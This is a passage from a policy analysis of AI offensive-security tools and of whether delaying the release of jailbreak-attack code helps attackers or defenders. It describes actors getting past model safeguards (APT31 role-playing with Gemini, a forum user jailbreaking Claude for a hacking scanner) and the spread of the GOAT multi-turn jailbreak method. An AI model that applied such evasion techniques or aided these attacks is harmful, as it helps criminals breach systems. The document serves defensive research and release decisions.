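Attackers have quickly become interested in published tools that use AI to break into computers. HexStrike AI, released in 2025 and designed for red teams, connects language models to a large set of existing security programs. A user can describe a target and let AI agents run the attack. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that within hours of the tool's release, people on dark-web forums were discussing how to use it against newly revealed flaws. According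 to SC Media, the target was Citrix NetScaler, a widely used networking product. Three flaws in it had become public the week before.

The forum posters claimed that HexStrike AI could cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to minutes, though they may have been boasting. Check Point also mentions attackers installing back doors through the flaws, but a back door does not by itself show which tool was used to install it.

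Google later found firmer evidence of hostile interest than forum gossip, because it can see what people ask its Gemini model to do. Google's February 2026 threat report, as quoted in Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*, describes one case in which APT31, a Chinese hacking group, tried out HexStrike's tools while using Gemini to look for weaknesses in specific American targets. The quoted passage describes a trial and doesn't report that HexStrike got the group into anyone's network.

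The same passage gives one example of how a state-backed group deals with a model's safeguards. APT31 told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and made up a scenario to justify its requests, neither of which needed an automated jailbreak tool.

Villager, the other AI hacking tool that worried security companies in 2025, came from the Chinese group Cyberspike. It combines the attack programs in Kali Linux with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses a database of 4,201 prompts to write exploits and make decisions during an attack. Cyberspike had earlier added two public tools, the remote-control program AsyncRAT and the hacking tool Mimikatz, to another red-team product, so some of its work was repackaging other people's code.

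Villager had about 10,000 downloads in its first two months from the Python Package Index, a public library of software. The claim about who downloaded it grew as it passed from one publication to the next:

- Straiker, the security company that discovered Villager, wrote of a "realistic risk" that it would go the way of Cobalt Strike.
- TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* reported that attackers were "most likely" among the people downloading it.
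- ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* told readers that hackers had downloaded it 10,000 times and were already using it in attacks.

A count of downloads can't support the last claim, because it includes downloads by researchers, curious students and software that copies packages automatically. Microsoft's PyRIT has far more downloads, and nobody treats them as evidence that Microsoft is supplying criminals. Attackers may well have used Villager, but traces of it on a victim's computer, of the kind Litvak looked for in malware, would be better evidence.

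### The scanner built on jailbroken Claude

The case that comes closest to combining the two kinds of tool emerged in July 2026. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) of Cato Networks describes a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim who jailbroke Anthropic's Claude and then built a hacking product on it.

Trim first posted a tutorial on a Russian-language cybercrime forum on six ways to get Claude Opus to help with forbidden work. Maor dates the post to 13 March, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to 31 March. Another member confirmed in a detailed technical reply that the methods worked. Trim wasn't selling anything yet and was open about wanting to build a reputation.

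On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans websites for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 assesses the most serious findings, and GLM-5, a Chinese model, writes reports on how to exploit them. Trim said Claude's instructions came from a leaked copy of those for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. Trim advertised a report in under ten minutes and offered free access to the first fifty testers.

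Alongside the two models, Trim used fourteen conventional scanning tools, including Nuclei, ffuf and gitleaks, which security professionals also use. This published software handled the part of the job that did not involve attacking AI. For the jailbreaks, Trim seems to have written prompts by hand and kept trying. The key to Claude cost $4 from a reseller on Telegram.

Trim's case offers evidence to both sides of the argument about release. Supporters of publication can point out that Trim made the scanner without an automated jailbreak tool, so withholding one wouldn't have prevented it. Those who favour caution can reply that Trim's tutorial was itself a published attack, that other forum members took it up at once, and that an automated tool would have saved Trim some of the work. Maor describes what Trim advertised and doesn't identify a victim, so neither side can tell how much harm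 the scanner did.

### PyRIT, garak and the attacks nobody sees

It is unclear whether criminals use PyRIT or garak. Neither tool appears in Microsoft's account of the Storm-2139 software or in Maor's account of Trim's product. This is only weak evidence that criminals don't use them, because a few well-described cases don't cover everything attackers do, and an investigator who wasn't looking for a particular testing tool could easily miss it.

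Use of these tools would also be hard to detect. PyRIT and garak run on the user's own computer, and the chatbot's developer receives only the prompts. If the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model and is targeting that, the developer receives nothing. An attacker could use garak to find a working prompt on such a model, then paste it into a chatbot by hand. The chatbot developer's records would contain one successful jailbreak and no sign of how the attacker found it.

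A large developer could look for use of published attack tools by searching its records for the exact prompts that garak and PyRIT include. It would probably find many matches, because thousands of companies run those tools on their chatbots before launch. The developer would need to know why each person ran the test to count the attackers.

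## How much time withheld code costs attackers and defenders

If Larkfield withholds the code for its jailbreak method, attackers and other companies' security teams can still write their own version. How quickly they do so depends largely on what Larkfield has already made public. If its researchers published a paper on the method before the reviewers saw the code, withholding the code doesn't keep the method secret. It only means that others have to turn the paper into a program themselves.

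Recreating withheld code from a paper used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI agents can now do much of that work, and several research groups have measured how well they do it, mostly on papers unrelated to security.

### From a paper to a working program

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early test from OpenAI, measured how well agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the task into 8,316 small requirements, so an agent could earn credit for part of a paper. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 26.6%. Both the agents and the PhDs had notes from the papers' authors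 clarifying unclear points, which an ordinary reader would not have.

Those scores are badly out of date. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published results for a lighter version of the test, in which a judge model grades the agent's code but nobody runs it. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 88.8. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on the lighter version, but the comparison is rough because Qwen used a different judge. Starace and colleagues found that scores on the lighter version only weakly predicted scores on the full one. Still, writing a plausible first draft of a paper's code is probably no longer the hard part of reproducing it.

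Reproducing the published result from that code is harder. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, asking them to reproduce one number from each within a set margin. When the code, data and trained model were all available, the best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers. When the trained model was missing and the agent had to train its own, the best result was 27%. When the code was missing, it was 15%.

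The fall from 41% to 15% gives some idea of how much difference missing code makes, but the three groups contained different papers, which may explain some of the gap. The four agents weren't the strongest available, and each tried each paper only once. They also gave up early, using an average of 29% of the allowed computing time in failed attempts. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which a competent human supervisor might well have caught.

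Agents do much better when something stops them from quitting. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent replicate four papers three times each without using the original code. Their software tracked the results still to be reproduced and blocked the agent from finishing until it had evidence for each one. All twelve runs finished, taking between 1.2 and 13.0 hours. Because the agent had set its own standards for success, Hans and Bilionis checked 39 of the numerical results against fixed margins, and 37 passed. The four papers date from 2016 to 2023, though, and the model may have seen code for some of them during training.

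Two larger efforts had mixed results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, a study of social science, more than 40% of the statistical estimates that the strongest agents produced exactly matched the originals, but even the best agent earned the top grade on only about a fifth of the papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from another big machine-learning conference. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers, but only 266 (about 12%) were fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

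Rebuilding withheld code takes time partly because papers leave out settings, which a reader has to guess and then test. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write that a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery". They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to fill in what is missing by directing a larger coding agent, with an hour and a fraction of one graphics chip to redo each figure. Faraday did better than leading models working alone on most of the tasks. If developers can train models to guess well, rebuild times should continue to fall.

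All of these tests are stricter than an attacker needs. A scientist who gets 50% where the paper reports 90% has failed to replicate it, but an attacker can still use a jailbreak that works half the time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system reproduced 30 published jailbreak attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, eight of them from the original paper's text alone. The attacks all came from papers that reported results on one of two standard test sets, and they may be easier to rebuild than most. The average also includes 22 attacks for which the system could consult the original code, so an attack whose code a company has withheld could take longer to reproduce.

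### How GOAT reached the open tools

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes a tester built at Meta that uses one model to try to jailbreak another over several turns of conversation. Meta doesn't appear to have released the code, and other developers wrote their own versions.

| Date | What became available | Days after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | Meta's paper | 0 |
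| 5 November 2024 | A version in Promptfoo that needs Promptfoo's server | 34 |
| 20 March 2026 (at the latest) | An open version in Augustus | 534 |
| 12 June 2026 | An open version in Strands Evals | 618 |

The November date comes from Promptfoo's *Introducing GOAT* (2024). According to Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs*, the feature works only with a connection to the company, so customers can't run all of it on their own computers. The security company Praetorian (2026) offers GOAT in its free tool Augustus. A volunteer contributed the version in Strands Evals, a tool for testing AI agents. NVIDIA's garak also includes GOAT now, but its documentation doesn't give the date it was added.

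Rebuilding GOAT does not take 534 or 618 days. The volunteer submitted the code on 10 June in *feat(redteam): add GOAT multi-turn attack strategy* (yeomjiwonyeom, 2026), and the project accepted it two days later. The commit notes list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a co-author. Most of the 20 months probably passed because nobody had got round to it. An attacker who wanted GOAT could have started rebuilding it on the day the paper came out, and would have had no reason to tell anyone.

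Defenders who depend on free tools had to wait. A team willing to use Promptfoo's server waited about a month. A team whose rules forbade sending test data to an outside company may have waited nearly a year and a half, unless garak's version came earlier or the team built its own. Teams also had to find out that a tool existed. Almost three months after Praetorian had offered an open implementation of GOAT, yeomjiwonyeom proposed the Strands version and described GOAT in the submission as having "effectively no open implementation". Praetorian's paying customers already had tests of this kind when the company promoted the free tool.

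GOAT is only one method, and others may have spread faster or slower. Praetorian notes that PyRIT supports Microsoft's Crescendo, which also works over several turns. But PyRIT is Microsoft's own tool, so this is weak evidence of how quickly outsiders could rebuild the method.

### Attacker models are harder to rebuild

A good description can save a programmer most of the work of writing code, but someone who reads about an attacker model still has to train one. For GPT-Red, that would mean a training run on the scale of OpenAI's largest.

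The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested had trouble even with far smaller training runs. The most demanding papers came with 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which would cost under $200 at the study's rate of $2 an hour. The agents succeeded in one of 48 attempts at these papers and used only 6.2% of the chip time, so more money would not have helped them. An expert team would surely do better, but it would still need a large budget.

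Larkfield's attacker model is small, so many companies and some criminal groups could probably afford the computing. They would find it harder to collect working prompts like the 2,000 that Larkfield used. Larkfield would remove much of that difficulty if it published the prompts, even if it withheld the model.

An attacker may not need a copy, however, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on easy targets. General models also keep improving, and anyone with enough hardware can download the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based. The time needed to rebuild an attacker model is therefore probably finite. An off-the-shelf model may eventually attack as well as today's specialist, but nobody can tell Larkfield's reviewers when.

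### What withheld code costs defenders

A security team that rebuilds an attack has more to do than an attacker. An attacker needs a program that works on one target, and finds out at once if it doesn't. If a security team's version fails against its own chatbot, the chatbot may be safe or the team may have built the attack badly, so a weak copy could give the team false confidence. To rule this out, the team has to test its copy on a model that the original is known to break. It then has to fit the copy into the system it uses for its other tests.

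Fang, Zheng and colleagues write that engineers add each new attack to the existing jailbreak-testing frameworks by hand, weeks or months after publication. They have some reason to stress this delay, since their own system is meant to remove it, but the dates for GOAT are consistent with their account.

Many defenders leave this work to the people who maintain free tools. The best indication of how many is Promptfoo's 350,000 users, though that figure includes people who tried it once and doesn't show how many could have written the attacks themselves. Unlike the team in Aracan's guide, which had to look up the word "jailbreak", a large AI developer can assign an engineer to a new paper on the day it appears.

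These defenders were short of working code long before any company's reviewers withheld it. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking papers on machine learning and security from four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that only 298 of the 744 papers in their study came with code or data, and only 46% of those releases ran. Just 20% of the repositories they tested reproduced the published results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives the share that ran as 44%. With either figure, about 18% of the papers had code that ran.

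Some conferences set up committees to check authors' code, but Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in how much code was available or how much of it ran. They spent eight person-years on 298 sets of material, or roughly a working week on each, so a company that releases messy code may save defenders less time than it expects.

Researchers now seem to share more code. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI model to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 77% had released code that readers could get, while 13% had usable data but no code. Most of the rest were theoretical or depended on material that outsiders couldn't obtain. The 77% figure isn't directly comparable with the one for security papers because NeurIPS covers all of machine learning. It also measures only whether the code was available, not whether it ran.

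Published code can bring its own problems. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), Rani and Rossow examined 509 sets of research material from leading security conferences and found insecure code in many of them. After removing false alarms, they judged that about 42% of the common problems could matter in practical use. A bank's security team has to check such code before letting it near the bank's network, while an attacker can run it on a rented computer and abandon the machine afterwards. The review recommends that researchers document what their code does on a network and remove any passwords or keys before releasing it.

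A careful release review could therefore help defenders, if the reviewers require working instructions as well as a licence. Such a review takes time, so some of the delay between a paper and its code may be worthwhile.

### Working out whether a delay pays

Suppose anyone who has Larkfield's code can use it immediately. If the company publishes today, attackers and defenders both start today. If it waits *D* days, each side starts when the code comes out or when that side finishes rebuilding it, whichever is sooner.

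Call the attackers' rebuild time *Ra* and the defenders' *Rd*. The delay costs attackers min(*D*, *Ra*) days of use, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, and it costs defenders min(*D*, *Rd*) days. It pays only if

harm from a day of attacker use ÷ good from a day of defender use > min(*D*, *Rd*) ÷ min(*D*, *Ra*).

The table works this out for a delay of 180 days. All the rebuild times are invented.

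| What Larkfield withholds | *Ra* (days) | *Rd* (days) | Days attackers lose | Days defenders lose | Delay pays if harm ÷ good is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for a published method | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Code for an unpublished method | 150 | More than 180 | 150 | 180 | 1.2 |
| An attacker model that neither side can rebuild | Never | Never | 180 | 180 | 1 |
| An attacker model that only large developers can rebuild | Never | 100 | 180 | 100 | 0.6 |

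With the published method, Larkfield delays attackers by one day and defenders by two months. The delay makes sense only if a day of attacks does more than 60 times as much harm as a day of testing does good. That might be true of a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely for most others. With the unpublished method, a day of attacks has to do only slightly more harm than a day of testing does good. In the last row, the delay can make sense even if a day of attacks does less harm than a day of testing does good.

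The calculation also gives the best length for the delay. Once attackers have finished their own version, further delay no longer hinders them, but it still hinders defenders until they have finished theirs. Larkfield should therefore either publish at once or wait as long as attackers need. For the unpublished method, attackers need 150 days, so the last 30 days of the 180-day delay have no benefit. If attackers can never rebuild the attacker model, the calculation gives no end date, and Larkfield would have to decide again whenever its estimates changed.

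AI agents affect the first row most. A rebuild time of one day for attackers seems reasonable for a simple method, given how fast agents now work from papers. It would have been optimistic a few years ago, when the Cyentia Institute found that attacks on ordinary software started months earlier if exploit code came out before the patch. The 60 days for defenders reflects the weeks or months it takes to add an attack to a testing tool by hand. But security teams can use agents too. If they cut their time to two days, the threshold falls from 60 to 2, and withholding the code delays them by only two days. Whether Larkfield released the code would then matter little to either side.

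### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation's worst simplification is to give all attackers the same rebuild time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts who can rebuild the published method in a day would do 10% of the harm, and amateurs who can never rebuild it would do the other 90%. Withholding the code for 180 days then sets the experts back one day and the amateurs 180, an average of about 162 days when weighted by harm. Defenders still lose 60 days, so the threshold drops from 60 to about 0.4. For the same method and paper, the delay goes from almost indefensible to easily worthwhile.

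But the amateurs may not have to rebuild anything. If one of the experts posts a working copy on day 30, everyone can use it from then on, and the average loss to attackers falls to about 27 days. Defenders can use the copy too, so they lose 30 days instead of 60, and the threshold rises to about 1.1. For a published method, a reviewer should therefore worry less about how long the typical attacker would need to rebuild the code than about how soon somebody will put a usable version online. Promptfoo offered a usable version of GOAT after 34 days.

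The calculation also leaves out the company's own use of the tool. Larkfield's team runs it throughout the delay and fixes Larkfield's chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, so the company's customers lose little by the wait. If those customers would receive half of the tool's potential benefit, the delay does half as much harm, and the threshold for the published method falls from 60 to 30. The remaining harm falls on people who aren't Larkfield's customers. Larkfield's reviewers may never hear from them, so a long delay could seem less harmful than it is.

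Finally, the calculation leaves out the possibility that a warning gets the weakness fixed. Suppose Larkfield privately reports the unpublished method to its competitors, and they retrain their hosted chatbots within 90 days. Publishing the code on the first day would have let attackers use it for those 90 days. If Larkfield waits instead, attackers who need 150 days to work out the method themselves will be too late to use it on those chatbots. The delay then prevents nearly all of the harm, except where people run open-weight models they have already downloaded.

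If the paper is already out and attackers need only a day to rebuild the attack, the same 90-day wait protects the chatbots for one day. To get the full benefit, Larkfield would have to hold back both the paper and the code until the fixes were ready. A release review that covers only the code can't delay the paper, because a separate publication review decides on the paper and may already have approved it.
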